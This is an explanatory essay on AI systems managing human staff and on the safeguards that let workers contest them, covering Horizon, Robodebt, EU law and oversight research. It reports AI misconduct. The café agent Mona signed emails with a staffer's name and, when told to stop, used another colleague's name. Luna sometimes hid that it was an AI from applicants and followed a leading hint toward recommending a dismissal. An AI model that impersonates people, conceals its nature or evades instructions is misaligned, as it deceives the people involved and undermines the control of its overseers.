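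The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Moneywise reported instead that Luna had failed to schedule anyone. Luna also booked an Andon Labs staffer for early on a Sunday when that person wasn't due to work. Errors like these are easy to catch because the shop stays shut or the wrong person gets a message. It is harder to notice that a shift has two people when it needs three, because the schedule looks normal until a delivery truck arrives.

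Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always say it was an AI unless asked. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling.

Staff had little authority to act when Luna failed. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorized any form of payment. The Next Web reports that it took them about two weeks of emails to buy mugs, which arrived broken.

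### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory. The Hustle reports that Luna answered messages about lateness with "no worries" and granted days off even when this meant closing the shop.

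*What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), an article by the HR consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, summarizes *Time* magazine's account of how the decision came about. An Andon Labs staffer asked Luna to find the handbook. Luna then noticed the lateness and recommended a formal warning. The staffer told Luna that the employee had already received several warnings offline, and prompted it to consider whether this person was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. It thought a person should break the news in a conversation. Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

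Luna first gave the answer its handbook prescribed. It changed that answer after the staffer supplied new information and hinted at a conclusion, in a prompt Andon Labs called a "leading question". The human review was a weak check because the reviewers worked for the same company as the staffer who gave the hint. Andon Labs also replayed the case with other AI models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict, and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the hint, they may show how readily strong models follow hints, as well as how they judge staff.

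The dismissal may still have been right. Lukas Petersson, a cofounder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier. The employee also had protections that most workers would lack under an AI manager, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote when it opened the shop that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and added "For now".

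### Did anyone argue with the boss?

None of these reports describes a worker at Andon Market formally disputing one of Luna's decisions, and none quotes the dismissed employee. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a dispute. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the same employee announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. These were attempts to override Luna, and there is no sign that the employee tried to persuade it.

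A coworker interviewed for Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) called the dismissed employee unreliable. If he had told Luna this months earlier, it could have acted without the handbook, but the article doesn't say whether he did. He described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. He was more worried that the shop was losing money. This was a disagreement with how Luna ran the shop, but he voiced it to a reporter.

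A manager that grants most requests gives staff little to object to, although Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers called having an algorithm for a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". The leniency mainly hurt Andon Labs and the customers who found the door locked, and neither was present during the shift to object.

The clearest recorded objections come from Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the baristas. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. According to Andon Labs' blog, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, and Mona suggested the high-speed oven. They replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas freely shared what they knew about the kitchen and Mona hadn't taken into account, but they had to object twice, and by then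 the order had been placed.

Later they put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". The joke was also a form of dissent, but the customers who saw it couldn't change the orders. One barista said Mona also overlooked requests for time off and often contacted him outside working hours, according to Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations*.

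Mona didn't always keep following instructions, even from its owners. It had signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it used another colleague's name, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. Mona may have taken the instruction to cover only the first employee's name. A clerk who gets an AI to correct the staffing for one Tuesday could likewise find the old staffing back the following week.

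### An AI supervisor that mostly said yes

If an AI manager makes a mistake that the staff don't challenge, a second AI might catch it. Anthropic tried something similar in its own offices, where an agent called Claudius ran a small shop selling snacks and merchandise to employees. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and gave too many discounts. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Claudius had to report to Cash, which set sales targets and declared that all financial decisions needed its approval.

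After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and credits gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount would have given up only part of it.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund. Anthropic didn't report how many of the requests should have been approved, but it concluded that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive. Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. Cash added little scrutiny as a supervisor, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence".

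In one case, both agents missed a legal problem that a person caught. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans this kind of contract, and Cash canceled the plan.

The objection worked under nearly ideal conditions. The employee knew a specific fact that was easy to check, had nothing to fear from Cash, and spoke up before anyone had signed. Cash also gained nothing by defending the contract. But Claudius could be just as open to false claims. A staff member once convinced it, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

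Checklists helped more than the supervisor did. Anthropic had Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and it then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 in this phase. Current models are far more capable, so the approval rate may be a poor guide to how an AI supervisor would perform today.

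### Horizon: shortfalls that never happened

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold, and if the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Horizon had bugs that made it show shortfalls when no money was missing.

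Subpostmasters were the first to notice problems in the Horizon accounts. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall of about £6,000 in 2000 and blamed the software. He kept objecting, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. An internal note shown to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry described him as "unmanageable". Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, phoned the helplines 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000 and won in 2007, leaving him with £321,000 in legal costs.

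Many callers said the helpline had told them that nobody else was having such problems. The Post Office received calls from all the branches, but each subpostmaster knew only about their own and, like the courier in Turkey who blamed himself when his pay fell, couldn't see that others had the same problem. The subpostmasters began to find one another in 2009, when the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories and Bates helped to start a campaign group.

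Until 2005, a subpostmaster could move a disputed sum into a suspense account while someone looked into it. The Post Office then removed that option, which left subpostmasters nowhere in the system to record a disagreement. To start a new accounting period, they had to make up the shortfall or accept it as a debt, and they had to phone the helpline to dispute it.

People inside the Post Office also had reasons to doubt the accounts. In 2010, a manager wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He later told the inquiry that his boss had asked him only for reasons to be confident in it. He warned in the report that if the Post Office commissioned an independent review, it would have to disclose this in court. That same year, notes of a meeting about a bug that affected about 60 branches recorded a concern that news of it could weaken branches' confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases.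 In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. People convicted on such evidence didn't see this advice until 2020.

From 2000, courts in England and Wales made the figures harder to challenge by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters were in roughly the same position as the workers who said they had to justify any departure from the software, except that the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the data the subpostmasters needed.

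A group of 555 claimants got the error corrected through a lawsuit. In December 2019, 19 years after Bates reported his shortfall, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By then, redress payments had passed £1 billion.

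Horizon showed false shortfalls and let Fujitsu's engineers change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Those faults alone would have caused confusion and a lot of phone calls, but managers decided to treat every unexplained shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt, investigators and lawyers chose to prosecute, and executives kept defending the system after they had reason to doubt it. The inquiry concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

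### Robodebt: a formula that worked as designed

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government compared the yearly income in people's tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while on welfare. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme's design, not a bug, allowed the system to spread the yearly figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

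An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can create a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. In each of those 13 jobless two-week periods, she receives the full benefit of A$600. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a period. Averaging spreads her pay across the year as A$1,000 per period, which would entitle her to only A$150. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 periods, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

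The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The department that ran welfare payments nevertheless put forward the proposal, which went to cabinet in 2015 with a statement that no new legislation was needed. The promised savings were a strong reason not to reopen the question.

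Recipients objected in large numbers once the letters went out. To disprove a figure the government had calculated, they had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Compliance staff had previously done this checking themselves by contacting employers. Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017, warning that the system was raising debts people didn't owe. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

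Another warning came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor and member of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. He made several more rulings to the same effect, and the government didn't appeal. Since the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the formula stayed in use for everyone else. An appeal can therefore succeed for the person who brings it without the organization learning, or having to admit, that a rule is wrong.

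In 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, almost five years after the first internal advice. At the time, a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, was about to succeed in the Federal Court.

By then, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 430,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it. It canceled or refunded the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost about A$565 million more than it saved, not counting the 2025 payment. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal",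 and heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt's computer did the arithmetic it was supposed to do. Ministers and officials chose the formula, put the burden of proof on recipients, and removed most of the case-by-case human checking that might have caught the errors. Better software would still have sent the wrong letters. AI managers carry a similar risk, because testing whether a scheduling system does what its owners specified can't reveal that they specified the wrong thing. The people affected by the system's decisions are often the first to find out.

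### What these cases can't measure

Horizon and Robodebt show that an organization can receive plenty of objections and learn nothing from them. Bates was objecting by 2000, but no one who heard him had both the power to investigate and no stake in the answer.

The Horizon and Robodebt cases don't show how often the owners of faulty systems ignore complaints, or whether software makes this more likely. Both cases became famous because the harm was enormous, and nobody has counted the systems whose owners listened and quietly fixed the problem. There is also no comparison case in which people did the same work without the software. A post office with paper ledgers and suspicious managers could also have accused honest people, though probably not hundreds of them over the same fault.

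The reports on AI-run shops have different weaknesses. Public inquiries could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, whereas most of what is known about Luna comes from the company that built it. Barmann called the shop a marketing tool for that company. Reporters also disagree about basic facts. The Star says Luna runs on Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web says it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web also describes months of progressive warnings to the employee who came in late, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's missing handbook and its habit of replying "no worries".

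Reports of the shop's losses differ. The Hustle puts them at $62,000 after four months, but Ynetnews reports that the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense. Yet rent was $7,500 a month, so four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the fall in the balance if it was paid from there. The figures can't show how much money a tougher manager, or a more argumentative staff, would have saved.

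Small losses are the least likely to leave a record. A grocery store that schedules two people every Tuesday when it needs three will not face a public inquiry, even if a clerk told the scheduling software months ago that dairy is delivered that day.

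## Safeguards that let people contest an AI manager, and how to test them

After cases like Horizon and Robodebt, an obvious safeguard is to give someone the power to overrule the software. European law now requires some companies to do this. The law mainly aims to protect workers from unfair treatment, and a safeguard can do that without correcting a Tuesday schedule that omits the dairy delivery.

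### Rights for people who work through apps

The strongest rights are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). It covers delivery, ride-hailing and other digital platforms, and its rules on algorithmic management also protect most self-employed workers. Platforms must tell workers in writing the main factors their systems use and how much each one counts. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported. They or their representatives can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

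Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and not punish them for using that authority. Workers have a separate right to talk to a contact person who can discuss and clarify decisions. The directive doesn't require that this person be able to reverse a decision, so a courier might quickly reach a human who can't change the outcome.

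Other provisions address the reasons couriers gave for staying quiet. Platforms can't retaliate against someone who complains. If a dismissed worker shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal. Platforms also have to provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another, and can't monitor it. A courier could use it to learn that ten others' pay also fell, but the platform won't find out from the channel unless someone reports it.

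The two-week limit is reasonable for a dispute over a closed account but too slow for most coordination decisions. If the grocery store were a platform and the clerk requested a review on Thursday, the store could lawfully reply as late as nine days after the Tuesday shift.

When a decision violates a worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation, and prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing or withdrawing the system. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt didn't prevent similar decisions. But scheduling two people to unload a delivery meant for three usually doesn't violate anyone's rights, so this duty wouldn't apply to the clerk's problem.

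Most EU countries haven't yet put the directive into national law, though the deadline was December 2, 2026. Only four met it, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were ready, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Until a country acts, its couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

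### Rules for other employers

Staff at an ordinary grocery store have to rely on more general laws because the store isn't a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Employers can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Employers that rely on a contract or consent must let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the decision.

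A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI manager's recommendation could count as an automated decision if supervisors nearly always follow it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which in the workplace covers those used for recruitment, selection, promotion, termination, task allocation and performance monitoring (ActuIA, *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*). Employers will have to assign trained people with real authority to oversee these systems. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, according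 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Act might not apply to the store's scheduling program at all. The Act treats task allocation as high-risk when it is based on people's behavior or personal traits, but this program mainly matches sales forecasts with contracts and availability. A program that gave the best shifts to the fastest workers would more clearly count as high-risk.

The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision at work, and state laws vary. California's privacy regulations cover larger businesses that use software to replace human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring, assigning work and firing. Businesses already using such software have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They have to notify workers beforehand and explain decisions on request. In many cases, they also have to let workers opt out, unless they offer an appeal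 to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. But an employer that uses the software only to assign work or set pay doesn't have to offer an opt-out if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Californians will therefore often get an explanation of coordination decisions, such as work assignments, but no way to change them.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. The state also bans uses that discriminate, but it gives workers no general right to a human review.

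Laws on warehouse quotas are narrower but have more of a track record. Since 2022, California warehouse workers have had the right to a written description of their quotas and to data on their own work speed. In 2024, the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon denied that it used fixed quotas and appealed, which shows that a company can dispute whether it has a quota to disclose.

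### Two signatures and one conversation

A dispute between Uber and four of its drivers shows how a court can judge whether human review is genuine. Uber closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocol required these employees to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

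According to the law firm De Clercq, a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human intervention, partly because the two employees had to agree. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. It found that Uber hadn't shown how its employees influenced the decisions or that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures showing that the risk team spoke to drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The court said the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

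The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The interview gave the reviewer a chance to learn information the software didn't have, which two signatures alone did not. The court was judging Uber's procedure, so its ruling doesn't show whether the drivers had committed fraud or how often a proper review would have cleared them.

In linked rulings against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the court applied the same law to coordination decisions such as matching drivers with passengers. It held that the companies had to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their relative weights (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not all of them.

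But the court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. A company could avoid having to explain a decision by adding a genuine human reviewer, even if the software did most of the work. Metikoš criticizes this reading and prefers the reading of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for platform workers by also covering decisions that software only supports.

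The drivers won in court but didn't immediately get their information. In October 2023, a judge found that Uber had failed to comply with the order for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). At €4,000 a day, that amounts to 146 days of penalties.

A larger case, against Uber, took even longer. In 2020, a French human rights group complained to CNIL, France's privacy regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating accounts between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

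Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that temporary ones were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the practices it was fined for. The complaint may have helped later drivers, but it came too late for those who had lost income years earlier.

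### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

These laws rely on a trained person with authority to notice when software is wrong. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, says oversight matters most while a system is running, because a person can still step in before its output takes effect. The law firm DLA Piper warns that reviewers may have little time, information or authority. A "recommendation" may also already be the default. A reviewer who handles 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight.

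Reviewers can catch software's mistakes when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a risk score from software, and a technical fault once made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

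Other reviewers make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10% outperformed it. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good.

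People often follow biased AI advice when hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations that favored some racial groups. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Professionals seem susceptible too. In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) found that 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

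Better software can also make reviewers less careful. In the experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those told to expect a better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with a weaker one. As AI managers improve, the people checking them may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps explain why the results differ. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to bring gains when people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better. For the grocery store, this suggests that a reviewer at head office who sees only the sales forecast would add little. The clerk would be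 a better reviewer of Tuesday's schedule, although he might be worse at judging how many cashiers a holiday weekend needs.

### Changing how the work is organized

Employers can go beyond their legal duties by building objections into planning. Researchers have tested parts of several ways to do this, but mostly on people working alone or under a human manager.

One option is to ask staff for their judgment before the AI shows its plan. The hidden-profile experiments support this, since people in them paid less attention to facts after learning others' preferences. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a version with individuals. Its 199 participants accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing its advice. But participants disliked the designs that worked best.

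Answering first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Asking people for facts instead of an answer might avoid this, because a clerk who reports that the dairy delivery comes on Tuesday hasn't committed to a staffing number. Nobody seems to have tested this on a whole crew working under an AI manager.

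Employers could also make an override as easy to record as compliance. The grocery store could ask for a one-line reason for a random sample of changed and unchanged shifts, instead of only for changes, and stop treating frequent changes as a fault. It would then learn why the manager calls in a third person every Tuesday, and could correct the forecast.

That is different from encouraging more overrides, which can be costly. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020) reports that letting merchants at an auto-parts retailer override a stocking tool lowered profits on average. It raised profits for newer products, for which the tool had little sales history. The experiment tested the power to override, and the effect of making overrides easier to record remains untested.

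Publishing who gets which tasks would let staff check for patterns over time, as the crew members Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted to do. New York State already does part of this by letting warehouse workers request their own speed data and combined figures for similar workers at the same site. A store could post how often each person worked at the register, on early shifts and at the loading dock. It would have to hide some details, since a run of short shifts might reveal that someone is ill.

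Workers at the US delivery service Shipt assembled such a record themselves after the company changed its pay formula. Calacci and Pentland's *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022) describes a tool that collected pay records from more than 200 of them. The pooled data showed that about 40% were earning less, which no single worker's records could have shown. This is good evidence that pooling can expose a pattern, but not that a company will respond or that publishing assignments leads to better ones.

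When a problem affects many people, a collective challenge can spare each of them from proving it alone. The Platform Work Directive lets representatives request reviews on workers' behalf. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay reasonable costs for an expert to help representatives assess planned changes to the software. Group action succeeded against Horizon and led to the Dutch fine on Uber, but both took years. Nobody has compared group and individual challenges to the same system, and groups may neglect a problem that only one worker has noticed.

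Another option is to name one person who can reverse a decision and has to answer by a deadline. For the Tuesday schedule, this might be a shift lead who can, until Monday evening, add a third person without asking head office. In an indirect test, teams of AI agents using Anthropic's models caught more sepsis cases when one agent was responsible for safety and could change any file. No experiment seems to have isolated how such a person affects staff under an AI manager. The role could also fail if, for instance, the lead's bonus depends on keeping wages down.

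These designs give people a way to get what they know acted on. An AI devil's advocate can only supplement these designs, because it may prompt people to speak but lacks the information they have, such as the news about the dairy truck.

### AI that asks employees what is wrong

An AI could also interview staff regularly and pass on what they report. The closest large experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. An AI can therefore get useful answers from people at scale, but employees have less to gain from describing a supervisor's mistake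 than applicants do from describing their strengths.

Tamme and Levin propose a direct test at a global consulting firm with about 30,000 employees. They plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants to one of three conditions for three to six months. One group would have no organized way to speak up, another would have surveys and a human coach, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The researchers would count how many suggestions each consultant made and how many the firm carried out, and would also measure well-being and job performance.

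The trial could show whether an AI collects more usable suggestions while making people feel less heard. The proposal dates from February 2026 and contains no results. A management conference accepted it for October 2026.

Some features of the design would make the results hard to interpret. The AI holds a conversation, while the human condition relies partly on surveys, so a difference could come from the format rather than from whether an AI or a human is listening. A third group with a weekly human conversation would help separate the two. The firm already surveys its consultants every week, so those in the group without a way to speak up might react to losing the survey. If the researchers keep the survey to measure that group's well-being, they will be giving it a way to speak up.

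Consultants on the same project may also end up in different groups. If one tells the AI about a problem and the firm fixes it, the whole team benefits, and the AI's effect will look smaller than it is. Assigning each team to a single group would avoid this, but would require more teams for an equally precise result. Because the consultants' managers would remain human, a favorable result would support using AI as a listener but would not show whether people are as candid with an AI that also assigns their work.

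### Planting errors to see who speaks up

An organization can test whether its own staff still correct mistakes without waiting for such a trial. It can put known errors into plans and count how many of them staff report. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check whether screeners notice.

Suppose a grocery chain prepares 80 harmless errors of similar difficulty. One assigns the forklift to somebody without a license, another books the same person in two places, and a third puts a delivery on the wrong day. The chain plants a random 40 before it adopts the AI manager and the other 40 afterward. Someone outside the stores keeps the list and corrects any unreported error before the plan takes effect. An error counts as detected only if an employee reports it in time to a person or system that can change the plan, so swapping out of the shift doesn't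 count.

If staff report 30 of the 40 errors before adoption and 18 afterward, detection falls from 75% to 45%. The standard error of this 30-point drop is the square root of (0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 10.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from roughly 10 to 50 points. The chain can be fairly confident that detection fell, but it can't tell whether the fall was modest or severe.

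The interval is valid only if each error is a separate test. If the 40 errors are spread over eight stores, one frightened crew may miss all five of its errors for the same reason. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same store, the interval widens to about 3 to 57 points. Planting one error in each of 40 stores would be more informative than planting five in each of eight.

Other changes, such as staff turnover or a busy holiday season, may also have contributed to the drop. The chain can check by planting errors in stores that haven't adopted the AI. If detection there falls from 75% to 65% over the same period, the drop linked to the AI is about 20 points instead of 30. With 40 errors per group and period, the interval for that estimate runs from about −9 to 49, so the chain couldn't rule out that the AI had no effect. To rule that out, it would need more than 80 errors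 per group and period.

Several choices affect what the test measures:

- Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Secret tests could destroy the trust that speaking up depends on, and the chain has to give the same notice in both periods because a warning makes people more alert.
- The chain should wait a few months after adoption, since people may watch a new system unusually closely.
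- Some errors should contradict a fact that only one or two employees know. If the chain plants only double bookings, it will measure proofreading and miss the loss of the clerk's information.
- The chain should also count false alarms about sound plans.

To measure how many errors its staff catch, the chain has to plant them in the finished plan, after the AI has made its own checks. To find out whether the whole organization catches fewer mistakes, it should run a second test that plants errors in the information used to make the plan. Suppose the AI catches 20 of 40 such errors and staff report 45% of the remaining 20, or nine. Together they catch 29, or 72.5%, almost as many as the staff caught before. In that case, the chain's accuracy has fallen only a little, at least for these kinds of errors, even though its employees have become much less vigilant.

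### What complaint counts leave out

A chain might be tempted to skip the test and count complaints. The table, with invented numbers, shows why that wouldn't work.

| Who makes the plans | Errors per 1,000 plans | Share that staff report | Reports | Errors nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | 60 | 75% | 45 | 15 |
| AI that makes fewer mistakes | 36 | 75% | 27 | 9 |
| AI that staff seldom correct | 60 | 45% | 27 | 33 |

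With either AI, reports fall from 45 to 27, but the store has fewer unreported errors than before in one case and more than twice as many in the other. Planting errors helps distinguish the two cases by showing what share of errors staff report. If staff report 45% of planted errors and 27 real ones, the plans probably contain about 60 real errors, as long as the real ones are about as easy to notice as the planted ones.

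Reversal rates, the share of challenges that change a decision, show what happens after someone speaks up, which a count of complaints does not. In a survey of platform workers in Texas that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them, and nearly half of those were later cleared. So about 15% of all respondents had lost access to work over accusations that were later rejected.

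However, a reversal rate is ambiguous on its own. If a company reverses 2% of appealed decisions, the decisions may be good, or reviewers may be rejecting almost every appeal regardless of merit. If it reverses 80%, the system may be poor, or workers may appeal only when they are sure to win. Planted errors remove some of this ambiguity, because a reviewer who rejects a report of a known error is wrong. Suppose the chain fixed 24 of the 30 planted errors that staff reported before adoption, but only 9 of the 18 they reported afterward. The share of all planted errors that it corrected would fall from 60% to 22.5%, a steeper decline than in the share that staff reported.

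A reviewer could get a perfect score by accepting every objection, so the chain should also submit some objections it knows are unfounded. This is especially important if the reviewer is a language model, because the models Wu and colleagues tested often gave in to a persistent negotiating partner.

The chain should also record whether the same error comes back. If the clerk gets Tuesday's schedule corrected four weeks in a row, the reversal rate is 100%, but the forecast is still wrong.
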